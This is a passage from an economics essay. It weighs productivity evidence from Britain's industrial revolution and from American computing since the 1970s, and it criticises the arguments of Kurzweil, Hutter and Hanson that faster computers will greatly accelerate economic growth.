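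The revised growth estimates imply that eighteenth-century Britain was richer than previously thought. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* points out that estimates of the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed, so if growth up to then was slower, the economy must have started out larger. The same work gives Crafts's figures for growth in output per head, 0.31 per cent a year for 1700–60 and 0.35 per cent for 1780–1801. Two decades of rapid progress in spinning had barely changed the national rate. Crafts still found a very slow acceleration when he redid the accounts with better data. In *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (2023), he dates the first peak in productivity growth to the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

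Harley's 1993 estimates for 1780–1860 show that even an industry with fast productivity growth could add little to the growth of the whole economy. The estimates weight each industry's productivity growth by its sales relative to GDP, as in Hulten's theorem, so the weights add up to more than 1.

| Sector | Weight | Productivity growth, % a year | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
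| Cotton | 0.07 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Wool, iron, canals, railways and shipping | 0.22 | about 1 | 0.21 |
| Farming | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.41 | | 0.55 |

Cotton's productivity grew nearly three times as fast as farming's, but farming contributed more to total productivity growth because it was about four times as large. If cotton's productivity had grown twice as fast, the total would have grown by 0.68 per cent a year instead of 0.55.

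The figure for "everything else" is much less reliable than it looks, because nobody measured it. Deirdre McCloskey, who introduced this calculation in 1981, estimated productivity growth in the best-documented industries and subtracted their contributions from the national total. She assigned the remaining 0.55 points to all the others. When Crafts repeated the calculation with his own lower national total, the remainder fell to 0.07. An error of only 0.1 points in Harley's total would put productivity growth in the rest of the economy at 0.14 per cent a year, about six times his estimate. The claim that most industries stagnated therefore depends on a small difference between uncertain numbers.

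### Evidence for broad technical change

Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, looked for independent evidence in Britain's foreign trade. A country exports a good if its productivity advantage in making that good outweighs its higher wages. Suppose British wages are 1.2 times foreign wages and British hatters are 1.3 times as productive as foreign hatters, so Britain exports hats. If a cotton boom then raises demand for British workers until their wages are 1.5 times foreign wages, and the hatters haven't become more productive, Britain will import hats instead. Progress in cotton and iron alone should therefore have narrowed the range of British exports, while progress in many industries should have widened it.

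Around 1850, Britain exported £4.7 million of linen, £1.2 million of silk and more than £5 million of metal goods such as cutlery and brassware, according to *The Book of T*, an essay on Temin's article. It also exported beer, glass, soap, candles, hats, books and umbrellas. Its imports were mostly food and raw materials. Temin concluded that the older view of the industrial revolution as a broad wave of improvement was closer to the truth.

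In *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, Harley and Crafts (2000) replied that Britain needed those exports to pay for food. The population was growing quickly, and British farmland could not feed it without rising costs. Foreign demand for cotton was limited, so each further increase in cotton exports earned less than the one before. Many other British goods had no close foreign equivalent, and customers kept buying them even as British wages rose.

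In an early version of Harley and Crafts's model, manufacturers outside textiles and metals made no technical progress between 1770 and 1841. Exports of these other goods still rose 2.3-fold, close to the 2.1-fold rise in the trade records. When Harley and Crafts removed the limits on farmland, the rise was only 1.2-fold, which supports their point about food. But the model also had metal exports rising 31-fold, when the actual rise was 4.5-fold, and output of the other traded manufactures rising 2.8-fold, when their own historical estimate was fourfold. The simulation shows that varied exports are compatible with stagnation in most industries, but not that those industries actually stagnated.

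In 1992 Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected more generally that national accounts are a poor guide to the period, because they miss much of the work of women and children as well as new products and new ways of organising work. They also rejected the division of industries into modern and traditional, since small workshops often adopted new methods without steam or factories. Crafts and Harley's revised estimates, published the same year, still showed a slow acceleration. But if the accounts miss improvements in small workshops, recalculating from similar records cannot settle the matter.

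Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth*, reports that opinion had moved towards the gradual view over the previous two decades. That view and Temin's argument for broad technical change are closer than they look. If manufacturers of other traded goods, with a weight of 0.20, improved their productivity by 0.2 per cent a year, technical change would be broad, as Temin argued, but national productivity growth would rise only from 0.55 to 0.59 per cent. Allen (2010) adds that many ordinary industries clearly became more productive between 1500 and 1850, whatever happened between 1801 and 1831. Slow improvement across many industries may therefore have begun before the famous machines were invented.

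### Growth after cotton slowed

Imports of raw cotton, a rough measure of the industry's output, grew by about 8.7 per cent a year between the 1770s and the 1790s, 6.1 per cent between the 1790s and the 1820s, and 5.4 per cent between the 1820s and the 1850s. Cotton's growth slowed while the whole economy's growth sped up. Cotton met Hanson's condition of fast early growth, but total British growth stayed far below cotton's rate.

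Cotton became a large industry, rising from well under 1 per cent of national income in 1770 to about 5 per cent in 1841. Growth of 5.4 per cent a year in an industry of that size adds about 0.3 percentage points to total growth, which was then about 2.4 per cent a year.

Output per worker hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, but it grew by about 1.15 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam contributed about 0.3 percentage points of that growth, and cotton, at Harley's average rate, another 0.13, which leaves about 0.7 points. Most of the rise in productivity growth therefore came from other sources, including ordinary investment in buildings and equipment and better methods in other industries.

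Cotton and steam could still have had indirect effects that this subtraction leaves out. Roberts, who perfected the self-acting mule, also built machine tools, and his firm went on to make railway locomotives. Skills learned on cotton machinery spread to other trades through people like him. Harley thinks cotton had little effect on other industries, apart from wool. But his evidence concerns cotton prices and profits, which would not reflect the skills that mechanics took to other industries.

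### Why growth did not fade

A run of inventions in a few industries should have given Britain only a temporary boost. One explanation for the lasting growth is that other industries took over as cotton matured. Railways spread from the 1830s, high-pressure steam from the 1840s, and cheap steel after Henry Bessemer's process of 1856. This describes what happened, but it doesn't explain why new industries kept emerging to take over.

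The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offered a reason in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). He divides useful knowledge into knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. Earlier societies made important inventions, but often nobody understood why they worked, so people could improve them only by trial and error and soon ran out of ideas. In eighteenth-century Europe, scientific societies, journals and encyclopaedias made both kinds of knowledge easier to find, and scholars and craftsmen learned from each other. This made each invention more likely to lead to others. Mokyr's account may explain the link Hanson noticed between scientific journals and industrial growth.

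High-pressure steam fits Mokyr's account well. Cornish engineers had shown early in the nineteenth century that it saved coal, but engineers put much more effort into developing it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why. The early spinning machines fit less well, since Hargreaves was a weaver and Arkwright a barber, and neither needed any science. Mokyr's account is therefore better at explaining why growth continued than how it began. It is also hard to test, since nobody has a good measure of how easily people could find useful knowledge in 1750.

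Allen emphasises incentives instead. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced workers with fuel, and he argues that such incentives applied to every industry. This helps explain why the machines appeared in Britain before France. Critics object that many inventions of the period did not save labour. Cheap coal and high wages also do more to explain why people wanted new machines than why they kept succeeding in making them.

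Direct productivity records for ordinary trades such as soap, glass, paper and building would be the best evidence of when the general change began, but few survive. If these trades were already improving faster by 1800, without using steam or copying cotton machinery, Temin would be right, and cotton would be an early product of a wider change. If they began improving faster only after 1830, it would be more plausible that cotton and the railways helped cause the change.

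## Computers and American productivity since the 1970s

American records since the 1970s are much fuller than those from Britain's industrial revolution. They cover the price of computing and businesses' output per hour, and economists have used them to estimate how much growth came from information technology (IT), meaning computer hardware, software and communications equipment.

### Solow's paradox

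In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The cost of computing had been falling rapidly since the 1940s, yet labour productivity, or output per hour, was growing more slowly than before. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, reports that it grew by 2.36 per cent a year in the eight decades before 1972 and by 1.38 per cent a year between 1972 and 1996.

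Oliner and Sichel (1994) judged the puzzle to be "more apparent than real". American firms had bought many computers, but computers were still a small part of all the buildings, vehicles and machines that businesses used. In the first half of the 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year. But it earned only about 1.4 per cent of business income, so even this rapid increase added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth.

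### How growth accounting counts computers

Growth accounting counts the use of IT as capital and more efficient production of IT as total factor productivity. For output per hour, the equation, which goes back to work by Solow in 1957, is

growth of output per hour = Σ sⱼ·(growth of capital j per hour worked) + gains from a more skilled workforce + growth of total factor productivity

Here sⱼ is the share of all income that capital of type j earns.

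Nobody can directly observe how much income a firm's computers earn. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated it by assuming that every kind of capital earns the same net return. For a personal computer in 1997, they put that return at about 4 per cent. The computer also lost about 30 per cent of its value that year through depreciation and 34 per cent because computers in general were getting cheaper. To be worth buying, it therefore had to earn 68 per cent of its value that year, or $680 on a $1,000 machine. If firms misjudged this and their computers turned out to be worth more or less, the difference ends up in total factor productivity.

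Economists measure the gain from making IT by weighting each industry's productivity growth as in Hulten's theorem. Oliner and Sichel inferred productivity in chipmaking from prices, reasoning that if the price of chips falls quickly while chipmakers' wages and other costs hardly change, chipmakers must be getting more out of the same inputs. But prices also fall when firms accept lower profits. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) cites evidence that chipmakers' margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so part of their apparent productivity gain in those years reflected falling margins.

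The gains from using IT and from making it are separate, so they can be added without double counting. A country that imported all its computers would still gain from using them, while one that exported every computer it made would gain only from making them.

### The rise of 1995 to 2004

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Oliner and Sichel found that it rose from about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the decade to nearly 2.7 per cent in the second. They attributed almost half a point of the increase to the use of IT and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together these made up about two thirds of the increase.

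Other economists using similar data got very different results. For the late 1990s, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution of computer hardware to output growth at about 0.6 percentage points a year. Karl Whelan's estimate was over 0.8 points, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh's was 0.36. Michael Kiley estimated that the contribution had been negative since the mid-1970s, because he assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work and that this disruption reduced output by more than the computers added. Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that, after adjusting for the business cycle and changes in price measurement, the whole increase in productivity growth came from making computers and none from using them.

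Productivity growth rose after the technology boom collapsed in 2000 and firms cut their IT spending, though many analysts had expected it to fall. In Oliner and colleagues' figures, productivity grew by 2.51 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 2.86 per cent a year from 2000 to 2006, although IT's contribution fell from 1.84 percentage points to 1.12.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, extended the accounts to 2012 and revised the figures for earlier years. The table shows their results for American businesses outside farming, with doubling times added. The contributions are in percentage points a year.

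| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, % a year | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total IT contribution | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Total factor productivity outside IT | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital, workforce skills and adjustments | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doubling time of output per hour | 44 years | 23 years | 44 years |

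Output per hour in American businesses grew about twice as fast in the nine years to 2004 as it had before, an increase of 1.5 percentage points a year, and then growth fell back to its earlier rate. The faster growth left output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and businesses kept that gain after 2004. Gordon's figures, which cover the whole economy, show a smaller increase of 1.2 points, from 1.38 per cent a year to 2.54 per cent in 1996–2004, followed by a fall to 1.33 per cent.

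The rise in productivity growth during the computer boom was too small and too brief to count as a new growth mode. In Gordon's figures, productivity growth peaked at only about 0.2 percentage points above its 1891 to 1972 average, so the boom roughly restored the pre-1972 pace. IT producers always accounted for less than 7 per cent of business output, so computing's rate of improvement had little weight in the total.

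At about the same time, in the mid-1990s, engineers shortened the interval between generations of chips from three years to two. Each generation cuts the width of the smallest feature by 30 per cent and so roughly halves its area. Faster progress in chips may therefore have contributed to faster growth. But the contribution of IT more than halved after 2004, even though Byrne and colleagues judged that chips were still improving rapidly. Manufacturing had moved abroad, and the share of American business output that came from making chips, computers and communications equipment had fallen by more than 70 per cent from its peak in 2000. American firms were also adding equipment more slowly.

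### The half of the rise outside IT

Total factor productivity growth outside the IT industries rose from 0.13 to 0.90 per cent a year, which accounted for about half of the increase after 1995. Computers may have caused this too. Computing is a general-purpose technology, so it could have led retailers or banks to reorganise their work, with gains that arrived years after they bought the machines.

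Oliner and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing industries. They found that changes in an industry's productivity growth were linked to its use of IT in the 1990s, but not after 2000. Instead, the industries whose profits had fallen most sharply up to 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards. This suggests that firms under pressure had cut costs, which they cannot keep doing indefinitely.

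Oliner and colleagues' other test gives more support to a delayed effect of computers. Official accounts at the time left out nearly all spending on things like reorganisation and company know-how, which can raise output for years, as a new machine can. When the researchers included the part of this spending that goes with IT, estimated growth was higher in the late 1990s and lower after 2000. Gains in other industries were also spread more evenly across the decade, so computers could have contributed to them throughout. But the researchers estimated this spending from how much IT firms used, so they partly assumed the link they were testing.

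Mismeasured trade prices also made the increase in labour productivity growth after 1995 look somewhat larger than it was. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that this mismeasurement accounts for about an eighth of the increase.

Even if computers caused the entire increase outside IT, their total effect would have been about 1.5 points a year, and it would have ended around 2004. From 2004 to 2012, total factor productivity outside IT grew by only 0.06 per cent a year. If better computers greatly sped up research in every other field during those years, something else cancelled most of the gain, perhaps the growing difficulty of finding new ideas that Bloom and his co-authors measured in chipmaking. However, the period included the financial crisis and deep recession of 2007 to 2009, so it is not a clean test of computers' effect on research.

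### Productivity growth up to 2026

In 2013, Byrne and colleagues projected that productivity would grow by about 1.8 per cent a year over the following decade or so, with plausible values from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. Growth reached about 2.5 per cent in a more optimistic scenario, in which IT prices fell faster and innovation picked up in other industries. Gordon expected productivity in the whole economy to grow by 1.3 per cent a year over the 25 to 40 years after 2007.

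Productivity growth has since been close to the middle of that range. It averaged 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 per cent from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). At 2.2 per cent, output per hour doubles in about 32 years, compared with 46 years at 1.5 per cent. The increase of 0.7 percentage points is about half as large as the one that began in 1995.

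Productivity growth is higher when measured over shorter periods. Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew by 2.7 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

These numbers change as better data come in. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, after finding that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. The 3.6 per cent figure may rise too, because three weeks after it came out the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

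The recent improvement in productivity growth could be the start of a larger one. In 1997, nobody could have known how long the rise that began in 1995 would last. AI and the upheaval in work after the pandemic are possible causes of the recent improvement. So far, productivity growth since 2019 has been slower than in 1995–2004 and close to the 1889–2012 average, which Byrne and colleagues calculate to be about 2.25 per cent a year.

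### The electric motor and general-purpose technologies

The economic historian Paul David offered a different answer to Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), arguing that factories had taken about forty years to benefit from electricity and that computers might take as long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

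Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

David published this before the productivity boom of the 1990s, so the boom is stronger evidence for his view than if he had proposed it afterward. But he did not specify how long the delay would be, and a comparison that allows for decades of waiting is hard to refute. Anyone can explain the slowdown after 2004 by arguing that firms are still learning to use smartphones or AI. Byrne and colleagues similarly suggested in 2013 that the gains from mobile devices and constant connection might arrive late, as those from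 the personal computer had.

The history of electricity also suggests how long such gains last. In comments that Byrne and colleagues cite, the economist Chad Syverson noted that electrification, after a long delay, produced roughly a decade of faster productivity growth. Growth then slowed and later picked up again. Computers have so far produced one such decade. A second would fit this pattern, but it would still be a temporary rise in growth of a percentage point or two.

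In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar examined 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants onwards. They argued that each new one creates opportunities for invention and investment as those from earlier technologies run out. In their view, growth would eventually fade without new general-purpose technologies, but a new one need not produce faster growth than the last or begin with a slowdown while people learn to use it.

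Their view resembles Kurzweil's claim that new paradigms allow exponential growth to continue, but applied to the whole economy. American experience fits it fairly well. Gordon shows that GDP per person grew at about 2 per cent a year from 1891 to 2007, a period that includes the spread of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. IT accounted for about half of productivity growth in both 1974–95 and 1995–2004, and for about 40 per cent from 2004 to 2012. Simply subtracting its contribution lowers productivity growth in 1974–95 from 1.56 to 0.79 per cent, so computers were contributing to growth even when Solow could not find them in the statistics.

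The subtraction exaggerates the effect, because without computers firms would have put some of their money and engineers into other things. Nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown in that case, so the view of Lipsey and his co-authors is difficult to test. Growth would also be steady if general-purpose technologies didn't matter much.

### What GDP leaves out

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He argued that much of the missing growth exists but GDP doesn't include it, because many information products are free or have become vastly better at the same price. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a critical essay from an American think tank, quotes his two main examples.

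Kurzweil compares a smartphone with the IBM 7094 he used as a student, which cost about $3.1 million in 1963, or $30 million in 2023 dollars. The smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. His comparison shows that people get a great deal for their money, but not how much the phone is worth. People value the first useful calculations highly and later ones much less. If each unit of computing were still worth what it cost in 1963, a phone 100,000 times as powerful would be worth $3 trillion, and ten phones would equal about a year's American GDP. Official statistics also make some allowance for quality. In the American figures for business investment, for example, a dollar of real spending on computers represents the same amount of computing power in any year.

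Kurzweil's other example is social media. American users spent an average of two hours and three minutes a day on it in 2019, and he valued that time at no less than the minimum wage. With about 186 million adult users and a federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, their time comes to just over $1 trillion a year. By his account, GDP included only $36.1 billion in advertising revenue.

Just over $1 trillion was a little under 5 per cent of American GDP in 2019. Even if all of it had appeared in the fifteen years after Facebook's launch in 2004, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, one-fifth the size of the slowdown after 2004.

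The method also values an hour of use at the wage users give up by not working, but their net benefit is only what they would have been willing to give up beyond that wage. Americans spent nearly three hours a day watching television in 2019, so the same method would value television even more highly than social media, and broadcasters were already giving it away in the 1950s. If social media takes time from television, only the difference between their benefits is a gain.

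Gordon makes this objection more generally. GDP has always left out large benefits to consumers, such as the disappearance of horse manure from city streets when cars replaced horses between 1900 and 1930. An omission that stays at the same percentage of output does not affect the growth rate. Unmeasured benefits can explain the slowdown only if they grew faster after 2004 than before.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined whether measurement errors explained the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. They found that official statistics understated improvements in IT equipment both before and after 2004. Because the United States made more of this equipment at home in the earlier period, correcting the errors raised productivity growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards,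 making the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. They treated free services such as internet search and social media as a benefit that people produce with their own leisure time. These services make people better off, but the benefit is not a gain in business output per hour, and it was estimated to be too small to make up for the slowdown.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Syverson tested in four ways whether mismeasurement could explain the slowdown. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used a lot of IT. By 2015 it had cost the American economy about $3 trillion a year in output, far more than most published estimates of the internet's benefits. If IT industries had produced even a modest part of that missing output, their true growth would have been several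 times what the statistics showed. Recorded incomes had also exceeded recorded output, which could happen if firms paid people to make things that they then gave away, but that gap had begun before the slowdown and came from high profits rather than high wages.

Surveys have since produced some much larger estimates. In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported how much money Americans said they would need to go without various services for a year. The median answer in 2017 was $17,530 for search engines and $8,414 for email. Multiplying these medians by about 250 million adults gives some $6.5 trillion a year for the two services, a third of American GDP at the time. The answers are unreliable because people were mostly imagining a loss that they would never experience. GDP also already includes part of the value, since many people need search and email for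 their jobs. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and others, used choices with real consequences for some participants and valued ten popular digital goods in 13 countries at about 6 per cent of those countries' combined GDP.

FAI identifies a practical obstacle to such benefits transforming the economy. Governments can't tax the enjoyment people get from free services, so that enjoyment won't pay for pensions, reduce public debt or fund the growing investment in computing that Kurzweil's model assumes. FAI also cites research by Mark Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that better video games led young men to work less, in which case free entertainment slightly lowers measured output.

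The table shows how far true output would exceed recorded output after twenty years if the statistics had missed a new growth mode. The calculation assumes that recorded output grows at 2 per cent a year, roughly the American rate since 2004, and that the statistics captured all output at the start. All rates are continuously compounded.

| True growth rate | What it would represent | True output after 20 years, relative to recorded output |
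|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | No slowdown after 2004 | 1.35 times |
| 4% | Twice the recorded rate | 1.5 times |
| 8% | Four times the recorded rate, the smallest jump between terms in Hanson's fits | 3.3 times |
| 120% | Sixty times the recorded rate, the smallest speed-up Hanson used to forecast the next mode | About 18 billion times |

Doubling the growth rate would require unrecorded output worth half of GDP after twenty years, or about $14 trillion a year in the United States of 2024. A fourfold increase would require more than twice GDP. Kurzweil's trillion dollars and the 6 per cent in the 13-country study are far below either amount. The 2017 survey comes closest, at $6.5 trillion. If all of that had appeared between 1995 and 2017, it would have added about 1.3 percentage points a year to American growth, but much of it would have come before 2004, because email and search engines were already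 in wide use by then.

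## Three arguments from faster computers to a faster economy

The statistics for the United States show no new growth mode, even after generous corrections for what GDP leaves out. Kurzweil (in 2001) and Hanson (in 1998 and 2008) nevertheless argued that progress in computing will shorten the doubling time of the whole economy, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter suggested the same in 2012. Each argument depends on a premise that connects cheaper computing to total output, and the arguments differ most in that premise.

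### Kurzweil's forecast of 2001

Kurzweil's economic argument is one part of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. FAI reports that he left the argument's key paragraph out of later reprints, so an early copy is the safest guide to the wording. The paragraph is in the copy that Molloy (2001) pasted into a February 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*. At least one later reprint, dated January 2025 on a website of Kurzweil's writings, also includes it.

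In that paragraph, Kurzweil wrote that the Federal Reserve regarded 3.5 per cent a year as the fastest growth possible without inflation. He thought the economy could safely grow that much in less than a year, and predicted that the "underlying long-term growth rate will continue at a double exponential rate." Later he wrote that the underlying growth rate would double about every decade. He concluded that share prices should triple.

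His argument runs as follows:

1. The price-performance of information technologies, and technical progress in general, grow at a double exponential rate.
2. These technologies deeply affect all industries.
3. Therefore the growth rate of the whole economy rises exponentially, doubling about every ten years.

The conclusion also requires total output to speed up in proportion to technical progress. Kurzweil neither states nor argues for this premise, and his mathematical model doesn't include it. In the model, spending on computation grows at a fixed rate, so better computers never make the economy grow faster. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why spending should not respond to the growth of knowledge. He noted that if it responded at all, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. In a discussion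 that Sandberg cites, Kurzweil tentatively rejected such growth because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

Kurzweil also cited as evidence American labour productivity, which had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 per cent a year afterwards, and at a rate of 5.3 per cent in one quarter of 2000. He argued that the growth rate had been rising exponentially all along, but too slowly for anyone to notice until the 1990s.

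This explanation doesn't fit a growth rate that doubles every decade. If growth was 3.5 per cent in 2000, it would have been 1.75 per cent in 1990 and about 0.1 per cent in 1950. American output per person alone grew at about 2 per cent a year from 1891 to 2007. To match that history, the growth rate would need a constant part as well as a rising one, for example 3 per cent plus a part that was half a point in 2000 and doubles every decade. Growth would then have reached 5 per cent in 2020. The only sign of a rising part was a boom that was about five years old when Kurzweil wrote and ended around 2004.

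In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) supplied the missing premise, that technological innovation drives productivity growth (quoted in the blog post *Hold on for the ride!*, 2005). He reasoned that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, the rate of productivity growth should too. Growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 would then become 7 per cent in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. At those rates, output per hour would have risen about 7.3-fold between 2005 and 2025, but it actually rose about 1.4-fold.

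Kling said the step was his own inference, and readers who discussed the essay on Econlib (2005), an economics website, immediately attacked it. The economist Barkley Rosser accepted that innovation might be doubling, since the number of patents had been accelerating for decades. But productivity growth had changed little between decades, as one would expect if each additional research effort yields less than the last. Bloom and his co-authors later found such diminishing returns in chipmaking.

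According to Kling's essay, the economist Simon Kuznets told his students that economists in 1850 and again around 1900 had declared that recent progress could not possibly continue. Kuznets thought science fiction writers had been better forecasters. His examples are a good reason not to expect growth to stop, but they don't show that it will speed up. Another Econlib post suggests how much the boom influenced opinion at the time. Its author would still have bet against Kurzweil on artificial intelligence but had come to take his economics seriously because productivity growth had increased.

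### American growth since 2002

FAI compares Kurzweil's paragraph with American growth from 2002 to 2024. The economy grew by more than 3.5 per cent in only two of those years, 2004 and 2021. FAI attributes the first to the start of the housing bubble and the second to the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but about seven years after he wrote, the United States entered its deepest recession since the 1930s.

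In the paragraph, Kurzweil describes how fast the economy could safely grow, not how fast it would. He blamed high interest rates for holding growth back, so he could argue that policymakers never let the economy reach its potential. But the Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015. Inflation was mostly low during those years, and growth still averaged only about 2 per cent a year after the recession ended.

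Kurzweil's statement that the growth rate would double every decade is a clearer forecast. Growth would have risen from 3.5 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2011 and 14 per cent in 2021, and by 2025 the economy would have been nearly nine times as large as in 2001. The United States economy averaged roughly 2 per cent growth a year and became about 1.6 times as large. Kurzweil later argued that GDP misses free digital products, but that cannot account for so large a difference.

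FAI found no numerical forecasts of economic growth in Kurzweil's later work. *The Singularity Is Near* repeated the World Bank's forecasts for the world economy, which were high mainly because China and India were catching up with richer countries. Such growth is weak evidence for a law of accelerating invention, because a poorer country can grow quickly by adopting existing methods.

To judge when a fast quarter would be evidence of a new trend, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly American growth from the end of 2020 to 2025. It then calculated the range that should contain 99 per cent of outcomes in 2026 and 2027 if nothing fundamental changes. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall well outside the range, but one at 5 per cent would not. Elon Musk had recently forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a claim the figures can test. The range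 is approximate because FAI estimated it from about twenty quarters, the earliest of them in the rebound from the pandemic.

### If progress accelerated in every sector

Kurzweil's law covers all technology, not just computing, and this defends his argument better than the growth record does. If productivity growth doubled every decade in farming, building, medicine and every other industry, the growth rate of total output would double too, because an average of growth rates doubles when all of them do. This would hold whatever the industries' shares and however easily buyers could switch between their products.

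This defence supplies the missing premise, but it needs evidence of acceleration in every industry. Kurzweil's measured examples come mostly from information technology. Total factor productivity hardly grew between 2004 and 2012 in American businesses outside the IT industries, and those businesses make up most of the economy.

Kurzweil could answer that computing changes the other industries from within, because all of them use it. But the gain in growth depends on computing's share of the whole economy, not on how evenly it is spread across industries. Suppose computing makes up 3 per cent of costs in every industry and its price falls by 35 per cent a year. Costs then fall by about 1 per cent a year everywhere. If computing were instead a separate industry with 3 per cent of all spending, the same fall in price would add the same 1 point to total growth.

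Kurzweil's own examples show the difference between a one-off saving and faster growth. He cited estimates that better information systems would save carmakers $1,200 to $2,700 per vehicle, or 5 to 11 per cent of the price of a $25,000 car. A carmaker can make that saving only once. He also reported that the oil company BP Amoco had cut the cost of finding a barrel of oil from nearly $10 in 1991 to less than $1, so another tenfold improvement could save at most 90 cents a barrel.

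The defence would succeed if computers sped up invention in every industry. That is a claim about automating research, and the falling price of computing is not enough to establish it.

### Hutter's economy locked to computing

Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, stated the linking premise openly. After summarising Hanson's growth modes, he suggested that computers might soon dominate the economy, "locking the economic growth pattern to computing speed". Output would then double every two years or, more precisely, every 1.5 years, about ten times as fast as the 15 years he gave for the industrial era. His argument has four steps:

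1. Computing power doubles every 1.5 to 2 years.
2. Computers play a growing part in the economy and may soon dominate it.
3. When computers dominate the economy, total output grows as fast as computing does.
4. Therefore total output will double every 1.5 to 2 years.

The third step is true if "dominate" means that computing takes nearly all spending, but false if it means only that every business depends on computers, which was already close to true in 2012. Every business also depends on electricity, but total output doesn't grow at the rate generators improve.

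Total output grows at the average of each sector's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. If computing output doubles every 1.5 years and everything else grows by 3 per cent a year, computing must make up about 73 per cent of all spending for total output to double every two years. For total output to double every 1.5 years, computing would have to make up all spending.

Computers' share of income in American private business was about 3 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's latest figures. Nordhaus's formula implies that this share would take about 10 years to reach 73 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 2, 21 years if it is 1.5, 42 years if it is 1.25, and more than a century if it is 1.1. For the share to reach that level within twenty years, the elasticity would have to stay slightly above 1.5, but Jones and Tonetti put it below 1.

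If economic growth were tied to progress in computing, it would also slow whenever that progress slowed, as it did between 1975 and 1985. Hutter's main argument for a singularity concerns computers that do research on computers, and it doesn't depend on this suggested link between computing and the economy.

### What fast growth demands of investors

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had already described how people arrive at Hutter's third step. He wrote that many expected the economy's doubling time to match that of computers, because computing speed and bandwidth were growing fast and they loosely assumed that most of the economy is at bottom computation and communication. He objected that extra calculations bring diminishing returns and that slower physical processes hold up the rest.

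One of his examples of a bottleneck is training. Computers get cheaper every year, but training someone who understands both computers and, say, hospital management still takes years. Another example is electricity. Most of its price pays for transport, so free generation would lower bills only moderately.

Hanson then used a simple model of investment to calculate what fast growth would require. People invest only if the return makes up for waiting, and they want a higher return when they expect to be richer later anyway. He expressed this as

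r = p + a·g

where r is the market rate of return, p is the rate at which people discount the future, a measures their aversion to risk, and g is the growth of consumption per person. With p at 3 per cent, a at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the return is 5 per cent. If consumption per person doubled every two years, g would be about 35 per cent and the return 38 per cent.

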